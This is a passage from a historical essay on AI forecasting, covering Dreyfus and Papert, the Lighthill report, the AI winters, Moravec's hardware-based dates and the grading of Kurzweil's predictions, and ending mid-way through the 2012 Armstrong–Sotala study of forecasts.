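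Dreyfus also pointed out that a fellow sceptic, Bar-Hillel, had repeated a forecast that failed. In 1957 the linguist Erwin Reifler had promised a machine in about two years that could read a whole page at a glance. Bar-Hillel quoted this as an example of over-optimism, then reported that the best estimates for a reliable, versatile print reader were about five years. A machine that could read ordinary print in many typefaces went on show in 1976, after more than three times the estimated wait.

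Dreyfus thought these delays had a common cause. People, he argued, have three abilities that the programs of the time lacked.

The first is "fringe consciousness", taking account of things without attending to them. Newell and Simon had published a transcript in which a chess player remarks that he notices an undefended rook, and then works out how to attack it. Newell, Shaw and Simon thought that a player considers fewer than 100 positions per move, so Dreyfus inferred that this player could not have found the rook by checking every piece and its possible defenders. He called this kind of noticing "zeroing in". Chess programs did only the calculation that follows it, which he called "counting out".

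People can also tell what is essential in a problem. A program by Newell, Shaw and Simon planned its proofs by ignoring unimportant changes to a formula. But before it ran, they had sorted its twelve operations into eight essential and four inessential ones. Dreyfus thought the programmers had done the part that took insight.

The remaining ability is tolerance of ambiguity. "Stand near me" might mean a few inches to a child in a crowd and a mile to a physicist at a bomb test. People make the meaning only as precise as the situation requires, but Dreyfus thought a computer would have to settle every ambiguity in advance.

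He used betting on horses to show what happens without these abilities. A horse's age and past results usually matter most, but sometimes another fact decides the race, such as the horse's allergy to goldenrod or the jockey's recent quarrel with the owner. A machine that checks every such possibility will never finish, and one that leaves them out will sometimes miss the deciding fact.

Dreyfus then divided intelligent activity into four areas and said how far digital computers could progress in each. These are his real forecasts, and the table compares them with what happened.

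| Area | Examples | Forecast for digital computers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple association | Memorising nonsense syllables, word-by-word translation | Programmable | Right, and largely done by 1965 |
| Simple formal systems | Noughts and crosses, checkers, reading a typed page | Programmable | Right |
| Complex formal systems | Chess, Go, difficult proofs | Programmable only to a small extent | Wrong: chess in 1997, Go in 2016, famous theorems in 2026 |
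| Informal activity | Natural language, riddles, recognising varied and distorted patterns | Out of reach | Wrong by the 2020s |

Dreyfus's two easy forecasts were right. His two interesting ones, about chess and language, were wrong, but the chess forecast took 32 years to refute and the language forecast more than fifty. Simon's forecasts failed within ten years. For several decades, anyone planning research in 1965 would have done better using Dreyfus's table than Simon's predictions.

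Chess and Go are evidence against Dreyfus in different ways. Deep Blue won at chess mainly by searching through possible moves, which Dreyfus called "counting out" and thought could not replace a sense of the whole board. AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, used neural networks to pick out promising moves and then searched ahead from them. This looks a lot like "zeroing in" followed by counting out. Dreyfus therefore described skilled play well, but a digital computer turned out to be able to do both parts.

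### The game against Mac Hack

Dreyfus wrote in 1965 that "no chess program can play even amateur chess". He liked to point out that Newell, Shaw and Simon's program had lost to a ten-year-old novice in 1960. In 1967 Seymour Papert, a colleague of Minsky's at MIT, arranged for Dreyfus to play Mac Hack, a new program by Richard Greenblatt, and Dreyfus lost. A computing newsletter printed the moves and, as its only comment, Dreyfus's sentence about amateur chess.

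Dreyfus protested that he had been stating a fact about 1965, not making a prediction. His sentence was indeed about 1965, so a program from 1967 could not refute it. But he had used the weakness of chess programs as evidence that computers were near the limit of what they could do, and a program that played respectable tournament chess two years later was evidence against that. *AI prediction case study 2*, the online version of part of Armstrong and colleagues' analysis, credits him with correctly predicting that decent chess computers were a long way off. This seems too generous unless "decent" means master level.

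He made one better forecast about chess, rarely mentioned, that a player who could find the interesting area himself and leave the counting to a machine would be a formidable opponent. Kasparov organised such games in 1998, and for some years afterwards strong teams of people and computers could beat computers playing alone.

### Papert's reply

Papert wrote a long and angry response, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). He separated three claims that he thought Dreyfus had treated as one: that computers have some limit in principle, that AI research had stagnated, and that the limit was close to what programs could already do.

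Papert argued that Dreyfus's case for a limit in principle held machines to a superhuman standard. A machine that ignores the jockey's quarrel will sometimes lose its bet, but so will most people at the racecourse. Papert seems right, because showing that a finite machine must sometimes fail does not show that it must fail more often than a person.

Papert's best argument was that even if existing computers had failed because the tasks were beyond them, a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity might succeed. Dreyfus had never considered this. Papert wrote that Dreyfus's theory of computation allowed for "no number between 'twenty' and 'enormous'". Later progress in chess, translation and image recognition supports Papert, since all three depended on computers with vastly more capacity than those of 1965.

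He was less convincing about the state of the field. In January 1968, two months after the deadline for Simon's four predictions had passed, he wrote that there was no stagnation and that one could more easily accuse the field's leaders, Simon in particular, of underestimating their achievements and prospects in print.

### "These methods will fail" and "computers cannot"

Historians disagree about Dreyfus. Pamela McCorduck's history gave Muehlhauser the impression that Dreyfus was badly misinformed and that researchers were right to ignore him. Daniel Crevier and Harvey Newquist give him much more credit. Muehlhauser expected to agree with McCorduck, but after reading Dreyfus's 1965 paper he decided that its criticisms of 1960s methods were largely correct, for roughly the right reasons, and that many of Dreyfus's opponents had misrepresented it.

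Much of the disagreement comes from confusing two claims. The claim that programs built from explicit facts, explicit rules and guided search would not make much progress with language, perception or common sense has held up well, but the broader claim that no digital computer would make much progress with them is false.

Muehlhauser thinks Dreyfus meant the first but often carelessly wrote "digital computer" when he meant a computer programmed in the style of the time. This reading has some support, since Dreyfus accepted that a digital computer could in principle simulate any physical process, including a brain. He objected only that nobody knew the equations and that solving them would take far too long.

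But he also made the second claim deliberately. He wrote that the machines he had in mind for informal tasks "could not be digital computers", and that in the long run researchers should think about "non-digital automata". In a later article that Papert quotes, he said he was arguing that digital computers, as a kind of machine, could not behave intelligently. Armstrong and colleagues similarly conclude that he was right about a great deal in 1965 and then pushed his predictions to extremes.

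Dreyfus missed a middle possibility, which is that a digital computer can run a neural network. Such a network has no explicit rule for recognising a face and does not need to copy the chemistry of a brain. The approach already existed in 1965 in Rosenblatt's perceptron, and Dreyfus later took it seriously. Dreyfus and Dreyfus, an essay he wrote with his brother Stuart, contrasts a school of AI based on logic and problem solving with one based on statistics and learning.

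One reader of *AI prediction case study 2* doubts that we can learn anything from Dreyfus, because he answered "never" to every question and anyone who does that will be right for a while. This is a fair objection to calling him a skilled forecaster, since a skilled forecaster should beat a baseline of "no change". Armstrong replied that Dreyfus also gave correct reasons. That is a better defence, because in giving them Dreyfus identified which tasks would be hard. He thought ordinary language and perception would be harder for computers than difficult logic problems, when many experts assumed the opposite.

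### The charge of alchemy

Dreyfus's title compared AI to alchemy to question whether AI was a science. Alchemists had distilled quicksilver from what looked like dirt, then spent centuries trying to turn lead into gold, and failure never made them doubt that their methods could do it. Dreyfus accused AI researchers of assuming that all thinking consists of simple, definite steps, and of likewise treating every setback as a difficulty to overcome rather than as evidence against that assumption.

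Dreyfus's main example was Newell and Simon's comparison of their General Problem Solver program with a record of a person thinking aloud. They reported that the program explained the person's behaviour completely, "with five exceptions of varying degrees of seriousness". Dreyfus asked what people would have thought of Galileo if his law of falling bodies had held for all but five objects. He accepted that scientists may keep a working hypothesis despite some exceptions, but he objected that Newell and Simon were already presenting theirs as an established general framework.

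He had a point about that claim, but the charge is too strong for the field as a whole. AI had public tests of a kind that alchemy lacked, such as whether a program could beat its opponent or translate a page usefully. Researchers also changed course after failures. During the 1970s, many gave up on general problem solvers because the general problem had proved so hard, and built programs for narrow tasks instead.

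Papert attributed what Dreyfus saw as stagnation to specialisation. He compared AI to aviation, where the pioneers built and flew whole aeroplanes, while later engineers worked on specialised problems and could not have built a plane alone. An outsider who looked only for complete machines would mistake this change for a lack of progress. The analogy would have been more persuasive if AI had already produced a working equivalent of the aeroplane.

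Two AI researchers, Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, had defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus replied that, by this definition, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards the moon. A 1982 *Fortune* article that Muehlhauser quotes called this error the first-step fallacy, in which people see a simple program work and conclude that the same approach will eventually lead to a useful thinking machine.

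The name "first-step fallacy" is slightly misleading, because some first steps do lead to later success. The perceptron was an ancestor of the networks that now converse and translate. The mistake is to use a first step to estimate how much work remains. The 1954 translation program and the perceptron were impressive for their time, but neither gave any basis for predicting how many more decades of work were needed.

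### Lighthill

In 1972 the British Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician with no stake in AI, to assess the field. In his 1973 report, he wrote that most researchers in AI and related subjects admitted to a "pronounced feeling of disappointment". They had entered the field around 1950 or 1960 with high hopes, and no part of it had produced the major impact they had promised. He blamed the "combinatorial explosion", the way the number of possibilities grows as a problem gets larger, which defeated methods that had worked on small examples.

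Lighthill also reported that respected scientists had written to him predicting general human-scale intelligence in the 1980s and machines more intelligent than people by 2000. He suggested comparing such forecasts with the results of earlier ones before believing them. His advice was sensible, and both forecasts failed.

He expected that over the next 25 years the automation of particular tasks would progress and merge with the industries that used it, and that computer models of the brain would do the same with psychology and biology. He thought the work meant to connect the two, mainly building general-purpose robots, would wither. In a televised debate in 1973, he argued that the general-purpose robot was a mirage.

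This forecast did fairly well for 25 years. In 1998 most useful AI consisted of separate systems for separate jobs, and no robot could do general work. The forecast has done much worse since. Neural networks, which psychologists and computer scientists developed together in the 1980s, are the kind of bridge Lighthill expected to disappear, and a single language model can now translate, write programs and prove theorems. But he set a deadline, so his forecast deserves a better score than a prediction of "never" would.

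### Whether missed forecasts caused the funding cuts

According to the usual story, researchers promised too much, failed to deliver and lost their funding. The first AI winter, a period in which funding and interest fall after disappointed expectations, supposedly began around 1973 or 1974.

The link between unmet promises and funding cuts is clearest in Britain. Lighthill explicitly compared promises with results, and his report formed the basis for the government's decision to end support for AI research at all but two universities. The link holds only partly for machine translation. The ALPAC committee found that a promised product didn't exist, but it also asked whether the work was likely to reduce costs or fill a need. Some researchers had already changed direction by then, including Harvard's group, which had dropped its work on Russian after its leader, Anthony Oettinger, became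 pessimistic.

The cuts were also less complete than people often say. One standard textbook states that the US government cancelled all funding for translation projects after the report. But Nelson (1967), a news article published in *Science* soon after the report, lists the University of Texas, Georgetown and the CIA among the few institutions that still had projects.

Other funding cuts had different causes. The Mansfield Amendment required the work funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency, to have a direct military purpose, which hurt basic research in general. Neural networks lost their funding after Minsky and Papert published a 1969 book proving what simple networks could not do. Rosenblatt's publicity may be partly to blame, but the book made a mathematical argument about a method and didn't depend on anyone's missed deadline.

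The AI researcher and historian Nils Nilsson doubts that there was a general AI winter in the 1970s. Muehlhauser reports that Nilsson accepts that the Mansfield Amendment and the Lighthill report caused difficulties for basic research, but says the promise of applications sustained overall funding. Nilsson calls the decade from about 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes". A student who visited MIT's AI laboratory in 1974 remembered it as growing explosively.

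The two accounts can be reconciled, because funders abandoned particular lines of work in particular countries while money for other kinds of AI grew. Missed forecasts probably mattered most where an official reviewer compared them with results, as in Britain. Nobody has shown that they had the same effect across the field, and Nilsson's account suggests that new promises could replace old ones quite quickly.

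### The 1984 panel and forecasts as promises

The new promises concerned expert systems, programs that applied rules taken from human specialists to a narrow task. One such program configured orders at the Digital Equipment Corporation and was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. Muehlhauser concludes that this second wave of hype was mainly about such products rather than human-level AI.

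In 1984 several senior researchers held a panel discussion about what might go wrong in AI. The chairman, Drew McDermott, said that people who had been in the field for more than about four years were uneasy because expectations might be too high and end in "disaster". In the worst case he described, within five years the US military's self-driving vehicles and Japan's Fifth Generation computer project would fail, the start-up companies would collapse, and researchers would rename their projects to hide the connection with AI. The term "AI winter" comes from this panel, where it referred to this scenario.

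McDermott said he did not think the scenario likely, even in a milder form, but a milder form is roughly what happened. The market for specialised AI computers collapsed in 1987, DARPA cut its spending, and the Fifth Generation project ended in 1992 without reaching its main goals. The scenario described the risk very well, but McDermott gave it too low a probability.

The panel treated forecasts as affecting the field as well as describing it. Sociologists of expectations, such as Harro van Lente, have developed this idea. In their view, a forecast about a technology is often a promise that attracts money, staff and allies, and once a funder accepts it, the researchers have to work towards it. A forecast can therefore succeed as a promise even if it is wrong. Dostert's was wrong about the date, but government agencies spent about $16 million on machine translation over the following decade.

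Such promises usually depend on an audience that wants to believe them. Oettinger (1963) blamed "over-zealous propagandists" for the idea of perfect automatic translation, but also the "wishful thinking of potential users". Bar-Hillel wrote that researchers had misled themselves as well as their sponsors, which suggests that few of them were simply lying. A researcher who believes an optimistic date will find it easier to raise money than one who doesn't, so funding can favour optimists even if everyone is sincere. Readers therefore have a reason to discount dates in grant proposals and press releases more heavily than dates that earn the forecaster nothing.

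The same reasoning applies to the sceptics, since a pessimistic forecast can help to make itself true. After the ALPAC report, American researchers had little money to prove the committee wrong, so the slow progress of the next twenty years is not entirely independent evidence that it was right. The lack of money probably had little effect on when machine translation succeeded. Researchers in Canada, Europe and Japan kept working on it without producing anything close to a professional translator, and the methods that eventually worked needed far more text and computing power than anyone had in the 1970s.

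## Forecasts from the growth of computing power, 1976–2005

After about 1973, few experts still discussed the possibility of human-level AI within the next few decades, according to Muehlhauser. Several of those who still gave dates based them on computer hardware. They estimated how many calculations per second the human brain performs, then extrapolated the fall in computing prices to find the year when an equally powerful machine would become affordable.

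Forecasts based on computing power were better than Simon's or Minsky's guesses in one respect, because other people could check the inputs. Grace (2015), writing for AI Impacts, lists these as the price of hardware, how fast that price is falling, how much hardware it takes to do what the brain does, and how much anyone is likely to pay for it. The last input moved the forecast dates the most, though it is easy to overlook.

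From the 1970s onwards, the roboticist Hans Moravec based forecasts about AI on the growth of computing power. The computer scientist David Waltz took a similar approach in his 1988 *Daedalus* essay "The Prospects for Building Truly Intelligent Machines". Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science fiction writer, relied on the hardware trend more loosely. In 1993 he wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He had already argued in 1983 that such a change was inevitable, although the process leading to it "cannot yet be predicted" (Fisher and Severini, *Making AI Inevitable*, 2025). The inventor Ray Kurzweil published the most detailed forecasts, in books from 1990, 1999 and 2005.

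Moravec, Vinge and Kurzweil all ended up with dates around 2030. Their agreement is weak evidence for those dates because they used much the same data and argument. Muehlhauser also describes the futurists who emerged in the 1990s as a tight-knit group.

### Moravec's first forecast and McCarthy's reply

In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, Moravec (1976) blamed AI's disappointing progress on weak computers. He estimated that the human visual system applies 10,000 simple operations, such as detecting edges, to a million-point image every second. The PDP-10, a common computer in AI laboratories, needed 160 seconds for one such operation, so it was too slow by a factor of 1.6 million. A separate estimate, based on 40 billion neurons that could each change state a thousand times a second, also found computers too slow by a factor of about a million.

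Moravec thought that $1,000 would buy the parts for a machine somewhat weaker than a PDP-10, and that computing would become a thousand times cheaper within ten years. By 1986, a million dollars would buy the equivalent of a million such machines, which he thought was enough to match a person. He wrote that "with enough power anything will fly," comparing AI to aviation, where refinements came after engines were strong enough to get an aeroplane off the ground.

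The price fell much more slowly than that. Moravec later wrote that $1,000 bought 1 MIPS (a million instructions per second) in 1990, roughly the speed of a PDP-10.

John McCarthy, Moravec's adviser, doubted the argument. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), he wrote that the ideas of the time might not produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power. He thought existing computers could reach it if someone programmed them well enough, though he conceded that the shortest path might include Moravec's millionfold increase.

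McCarthy's best objection was that if speed were the only obstacle, a slow computer could still do the job slowly. By Moravec's figures, a PDP-10 would need 160,000 seconds, or just under two days, to process one image fully. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, so he should have been able to demonstrate a brute-force solution to vision.

### Moravec's 1998 calculation

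Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, gives a better version of the estimate. It starts from the retina, whose job is fairly well understood:

1. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection. Matching the retina therefore takes 1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 1 billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.
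3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes about 100 million MIPS, or 100 trillion instructions per second.
4. Human-like machines will make economic sense when their "brains" cost about $1,000.

In 1990 $1,000 bought 1 MIPS, so computing had to become 100 million times cheaper. That is 26.6 doublings of the power one can buy for the same money. If each doubling takes $d$ years, the date is

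$$1990 + d\,\log_2(100{,}000{,}000) \approx 1990 + 26.6\,d.$$

Moravec wrote that the doubling time had been two years after the war and 18 months in the 1980s, and seemed to be 12 months by the late 1990s. He read his own date, "before 2030", off a graph. The formula gives almost the same date if the doubling time is 18 months. The table also shows how the date changes if the brain needs ten or a thousand times the computing power he estimated.

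| Doubling time | Moravec's brain estimate | Ten times larger | A thousand times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2017 | 2020 | 2027 |
| 18 months | 2030 | 2035 | 2045 |
| 24 months | 2043 | 2050 | 2063 |

If the estimate of the brain's computing power is wrong by a factor of ten, the forecast date moves by only three to seven years, and if it is wrong by a factor of a thousand, the date moves by 10 to 20 years. This is the method's main attraction, since nobody knows the brain's computing power with any precision. But the date is very sensitive to the doubling time, and differs by 27 years between the top and bottom rows of the table even if the brain estimate is exactly right.

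The forecast date also depends heavily on the assumed budget. *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004) describes how Moravec's own forecasts changed. In 1974 he thought that a project on the scale of the Apollo programme could achieve human-level AI in about ten years for a few billion dollars. By the end of the 1970s he expected a suitable supercomputer in about 20 years, and in the 1990s he settled on a $1,000 computer by about 2030. His estimate of the computing power needed to match the brain rose a hundredfold over this period. If computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months, that increase accounts for about ten years of the delay, and the change in budget from a few billion dollars to $1,000 accounts for roughly 30.

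### Scoring the hardware forecasts

Moravec's 1998 hardware forecast has proved fairly accurate. In 2024 a graphics card with a list price of $999 could do about 50 trillion ordinary calculations a second, and several times as many of the less precise ones that neural networks use. That is close to the 100 trillion for $1,000 that he forecast, and several years before his deadline. However, a graphics card is not a complete computer, and it reaches these speeds only on work that can be split into many parallel pieces.

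Moravec's memory forecast was much less accurate. He assumed that computers would keep about one megabyte of memory for each MIPS, so his brain-equivalent machine needed 100 million megabytes. The same graphics card had 16,000 megabytes, about one six-thousandth of that.

Kurzweil's hardware forecast was bolder. He put the brain at 20 million billion calculations per second, 200 times Moravec's figure, but expected a $4,000 computer (in 1999 dollars) to match it by 2019. The Future and Cosmos blog post *Kurzweil's bad predictions about 2019* (2019) compares this with an Apple iMac Pro that cost over $10,000 and did 11 trillion calculations per second, about 1,800 times too slow. The comparison is a little unfair because graphics cards did far more calculations for the money, but even as many cards as Kurzweil's price would buy would have been at least thirty times too slow.

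Kurzweil missed by so much mainly because he expected the growth rate to keep rising. He accepted that any single technology levels off eventually, but argued that new ones would take over and produce ever faster growth. He called this the law of accelerating returns, though it is doubtful whether it is a law in the scientific sense. In a 2022 review of futurists' predictions, the programmer Dan Luu objects that Kurzweil fitted a curve to points from the age of silicon chips plus one much older point, which forced the curve to bend upwards. Engineers already expected the recent burst of faster progress to end, and Luu recalls that undergraduate courses taught this at the time.

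Armstrong and colleagues are less critical of the basic trend. They argue that it is hard to imagine a recent history in which technological civilisation continued but computing did not grow exponentially, and that the trend had already survived changes in the underlying technology. Both sides seem partly right. Computing kept getting cheaper exponentially, but the rate did not accelerate, and from the mid-2000s most of the gain came from doing more calculations in parallel instead of doing each one faster.

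### Scoring the brain estimate

The brain estimate is much harder to score because brains don't execute instructions. Moravec's figure allows only 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, which he admitted was probably too few to simulate a real one. He was estimating the computing power that very efficient programs would need to imitate what groups of about a thousand neurons do. Such programs existed only for a few tasks, such as edge detection, so the figure was partly a guess about future software.

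Moravec thought that chess supported his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue roughly equalled Kasparov, and its chess chips did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, about 1/30 of Moravec's estimate. He considered it plausible that Kasparov could use his brain for chess with an efficiency of 1/30, but he had no independent measurement of that efficiency. If Deep Blue had needed only a hundredth of the computing power, an efficiency of 1/3,000 would have seemed plausible too, so the comparison could hardly have contradicted his estimate.

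Language models now provide a rough test of Moravec's estimate. LLaMa-3.1-405B, which did well in the imitation game, needs about 800 billion calculations to produce each word or piece of a word. A computer with Moravec's 100 trillion calculations per second and enough fast memory could therefore produce more than a hundred of these a second, faster than anyone talks. His estimate seems adequate for conversation. But Meta used about $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ calculations to train the model, which would have taken Moravec's computer 12,000 years.

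### Whether enough hardware brings the capability

The remaining assumption is that once the hardware exists, human-level AI will soon follow. Moravec defended it with a history of the field. He wrote that general computer power grew a hundred thousandfold between 1960 and 1990, but individual AI programs still ran on about 1 MIPS because researchers had to use smaller and cheaper machines. From 1990 the power available to researchers doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and programs began to read print, recognise speech and steer cars.

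The later success of neural networks is strong evidence that he was right about what had been holding AI back. It also answers McCarthy's objection about slow computers, because a slow machine can demonstrate an existing program but is impractical for one that has to learn from examples. The network that transformed image recognition in 2012 learned from 1.2 million pictures, going through the whole set about ninety times. At McCarthy's two days per picture, a single pass would have taken more than 6,000 years.

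In a 1998 essay, Moravec also predicted that companies would train systems on "big computers at the factory", perhaps a thousand times as powerful as a robot's own, and copy the results into many cheaper machines. AI companies now do much the same with language models. The same essay argues that nobody would use a $20 million supercomputer to develop one artificial person when real people are so cheap, but copying lets a company spread the cost of training over millions of users.

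But the success of large-scale training doesn't show that a particular amount of computing power brings human-level intelligence. The fastest supercomputer passed 100 trillion calculations per second in 2005, and nothing like human-level AI appeared that year or in the following decade. Researchers had no access to that machine, but if that explains the failure, the forecast depends on a further assumption about who gets the hardware and how long they need to experiment with it.

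The forecasts also left out two essentials of language models, an enormous supply of digital text and a network design that researchers at Google published in 2017. McCarthy was therefore right that the ideas of 1976 were not enough, but he had much less support for his belief that the computers of 1976 were powerful enough. Nobody has proved that a PDP-10 could never be as intelligent as a person, but fifty years of work have produced no sign of a program that would make it that intelligent.

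If the method were right about capability as well as hardware, abilities should also arrive in a sensible order. Moravec compared progress to a flood rising over a landscape, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand–eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. The forecast was partly right, since machines were proving famous theorems by 2026 while robots still lagged behind people at skilled manual work. But machines learned to hold typed conversations, which he would presumably have placed fairly high up, before they learned most manual skills.

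### Five grades for Kurzweil

Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* lists predictions for 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. They cover much more than computing power, including education, medicine and war. People who have graded the predictions have reached very different conclusions about them.

| Grader | Predictions graded | Share judged right |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 147 for 2009 | 86% |
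| Armstrong's volunteers | 172 statements for 2009 | 42% |
| Youtopia volunteers | The same predictions for 2009 | 30% |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 105 statements for 2019 | About 24% |
| Luu | 59 from several books, for dates up to 2019 | 7% |

Kurzweil's figure comes from *How My Predictions Are Faring*, his 2010 review of his own record. He counted 115 predictions as correct and 12 more as "essentially correct", meaning off by a year or two. An earlier count gave him 102 out of 108. He had a financial interest in the result. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* points out that his businesses depended on the credibility of his vision, including Singularity University, which charged $15,000 for a nine-day course.

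Stuart Armstrong split the same forecasts into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to assess them in random order. The volunteers were lenient about timing, accepting anything that was true by 2011. Of their 531 assessments, 27% were "true", 15% "weakly true", 46% "false" or "weakly false", and the rest undecided. One volunteer supplied almost a third of the assessments, but giving each volunteer equal weight barely changed the result. Armstrong reported in *Assessing Kurzweil* that a separate group on the volunteering site Youtopia was harsher, but that exercise was neither blinded nor randomised.

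Kurzweil and the volunteers disagree partly because they interpret ordinary words differently. One commenter on Armstrong's results suggested that Kurzweil calls a technology "common" once it is on sale, while other people expect to see it around them. Splitting a forecast into separate statements also affects the score. Kurzweil predicted that long-distance roads would be intelligent and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. A volunteer marked the first statement false and the second true, which gives Kurzweil half marks for a forecast that most readers would call wrong.

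Thirty-four volunteers made 3,078 assessments of the predictions for 2019. About 12% of the assessments were "true", 12% "weakly true" and half simply "false". The five predictions that everyone called false were mostly about virtual reality, such as three-dimensional images in routine phone calls. One of the best-rated predictions was that people would use near-unbreakable encryption but privacy would remain a major issue, which was far from obvious in 1999.

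Luu counted four of 59 predictions as correct, which gives his figure of 7%. Including some doubtful cases would make it seven of 62. He used a list from Wikipedia that an associate of Kurzweil's had cited as evidence for the 86%. When a prediction had several parts, Luu required all of them to be true. Kurzweil had said that by 2009 people would use computers the size of rings, pins, credit cards and books, and Luu marked this wrong because only the part about books had come true. He did not grade three forecasts about computing power because he considers raw calculations per second a meaningless measure. The list did not include one of Kurzweil's best predictions, made in 1990, that a computer would beat the world's best chess player by 2000.

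Luu's 7% isn't directly comparable with the volunteers' 42%, because his list includes the much less successful forecasts for 2019. His strictness doesn't seem to come from hostility to AI, since he was just as strict with Ed Zitron, a prominent critic of the industry, in *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?* (2026).

Luu also objects to how Armstrong added up the votes. Volunteers could skip statements, so 12% of votes being "true" does not mean that 12% of the statements were true. Luu instead averaged the votes for each 2019 statement, on a scale from 1 for true to 5 for false, and found that only three of the 105, or 3%, rounded to "true". The objection is correct, but averaging has a similar problem because it pulls disputed statements towards the middle. A statement that four people call true and one calls false scores 1.8, which rounds to "weakly true". Only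 32 statements, or 30%, rounded to "false", although half the votes were "false". The 3% therefore counts only near-unanimous successes and is not a fair estimate of Kurzweil's accuracy.

Even if reviewers agreed on the percentage of predictions that came true, it would be unclear whether that percentage was good. Armstrong and colleagues call 42% impressive because many of the predictions were quite specific. Luu replies that the successes were mostly dull predictions, such as the continued spread of cochlear implants. Holden Karnofsky, discussing other futurists on his blog Cold Takes, admits that there is no clear numerical benchmark for a good or bad record. Informed people's judgments of the same predictions in 1999 would have provided a benchmark, but nobody collected them.

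The volunteers' figures still seem the fairest of the five. They suggest that Kurzweil was right somewhat less than half the time over ten years and perhaps a quarter of the time over twenty, and that his own score is far too high. Some of his failed predictions came true later than he expected. A reader who returned to *Assessing Kurzweil* in 2020 noted that his forecasts about speech recognition and translation had come true only in the previous few years, while there was still no sign of chips made of carbon nanotubes. The same reader thought Kurzweil had done better on software than on hardware, even though his method starts from hardware.

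### Kurzweil's forecast for 2029

Kurzweil's best-known forecast is that a machine will pass the Turing test by 2029. In 2002 he made a $20,000 bet on it with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor. Under the rules they agreed on, each of three judges interviews a computer and three people for two hours each. The computer must convince at least two judges that it is human, and the judges must on balance rank it at least as human as two of the three people.

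The forecast is still open in December 2026 and cannot fail until the end of 2029. Language models have already fooled ordinary people in shorter tests, so Kurzweil has a good chance of winning. The main doubt is whether they could also fool judges who know how such models work and have two hours to probe them. If a machine passes in time, Kurzweil will have been right about the date, but the result will only modestly support his method. By his own figures, a computer as powerful as a brain should have been on sale for $4,000 ten years earlier.

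## Statistical studies of the record, 2012–2022

People remember forecasts like Simon's and Kurzweil's partly because they were bold, so these may be a poor guide to what informed people generally expected. In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala analysed a large collection of published predictions to get a more representative picture. They concluded that experts date human-level AI no differently from anyone else, and that both groups tend to put it 15 to 25 years away. The conclusion about experts came from a spreadsheet mistake. The 15-to-25-year pattern has held up better, but it is weaker evidence of bias than it sounds.

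### How the 2012 study worked

The data came from the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter searched the literature on its behalf and found 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 implied a date for human-level AI.

Forecasters had expressed their dates in many different ways, so Armstrong reduced each one to a single year using a few rules:

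- If the forecaster gave a range, he took the midpoint.
- If the forecaster gave a year with a 50% probability, he took that year.
- If the source summarised several experts' opinions, he took the median expert's date.
- If the forecaster dated only something weaker or stronger than human-level AI, he used that date unchanged. The list had about as many forecasts of one kind as of the other.

These rules are reasonable, but they can distort what people meant. People who say "in about 100 years" and people who say "within about 100 years" probably have similar dates in mind, yet the midpoint rule could put their forecasts fifty years apart, as AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* points out. The rules also discard uncertainty. They would turn McCarthy's 1977 estimate of "five to 500 years" into a forecast for 2229, which he surely didn't intend.

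The resulting dates were often fifty years apart, and seven fell after 2100. This spread is good evidence of inaccuracy even before anyone knows the right date, because if two dates are fifty years apart, at least one must be wrong by 25 years or more.

The study could provide little other evidence about accuracy. Human-level AI did not exist in 2012, so 15 of the 95 forecasts had already failed and the other 80 were still pending. Armstrong and Sotala therefore mostly compared forecasts with one another.

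### Why they expected experts to do badly

Armstrong and Sotala had reasons to distrust the experts before looking at the data. Psychologists had found that experts do best when the task repeats, when they can break the problem into parts, and when they soon learn whether they were right. A weather forecaster makes a new prediction every day and can check it the next morning, while someone forecasting human-level AI is predicting a unique event and may not live to learn the result. Of ten conditions that favour good expert judgement, Armstrong and Sotala thought AI forecasting clearly met only one, that people expect some errors.

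A forecaster can make the task easier by building a model or by making interim predictions that others can check. Moravec did some of this with his hardware estimates. Armstrong and Sotala were surprised by how many others simply reported a feeling, and they cite Good's 1962 forecast as an example. The example is a little unfair to Good, who gave an argument about lizards and babies, although his date does seem to have been a guess.

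They also thought that forecasters often ignored the difference between hard work, which people can schedule fairly well, and insight, which they can't. Video games take a good deal of creative work, yet they tend to come out only somewhat late and rarely absurdly late. Their example of a problem that needs insight was the Riemann hypothesis, and nobody in 2012 could have scheduled a proof of it. Human-level AI is even harder to schedule in one respect, because mathematicians know exactly what they are trying to prove, whereas nobody can list the insights that AI still needs.

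The possible need for new insight is a serious objection to forecasts based on computing power. These forecasts are valid only if hard work is enough to build AI, and Armstrong and Sotala found that forecasters often didn't argue for this assumption. The objection justifies wider error bars in both directions but doesn't show that the dates are too early, since an insight can also come sooner than anyone expects.

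### The mistake about experts

The study compared 62 "expert" forecasts with 33 "non-expert" ones. Of the expert forecasts, 21 (34%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 (39%) of the non-expert ones. Graphs of the two groups looked almost identical. Armstrong and Sotala took this as a sign that experts and non-experts were using similar reasoning, and that expertise added nothing.

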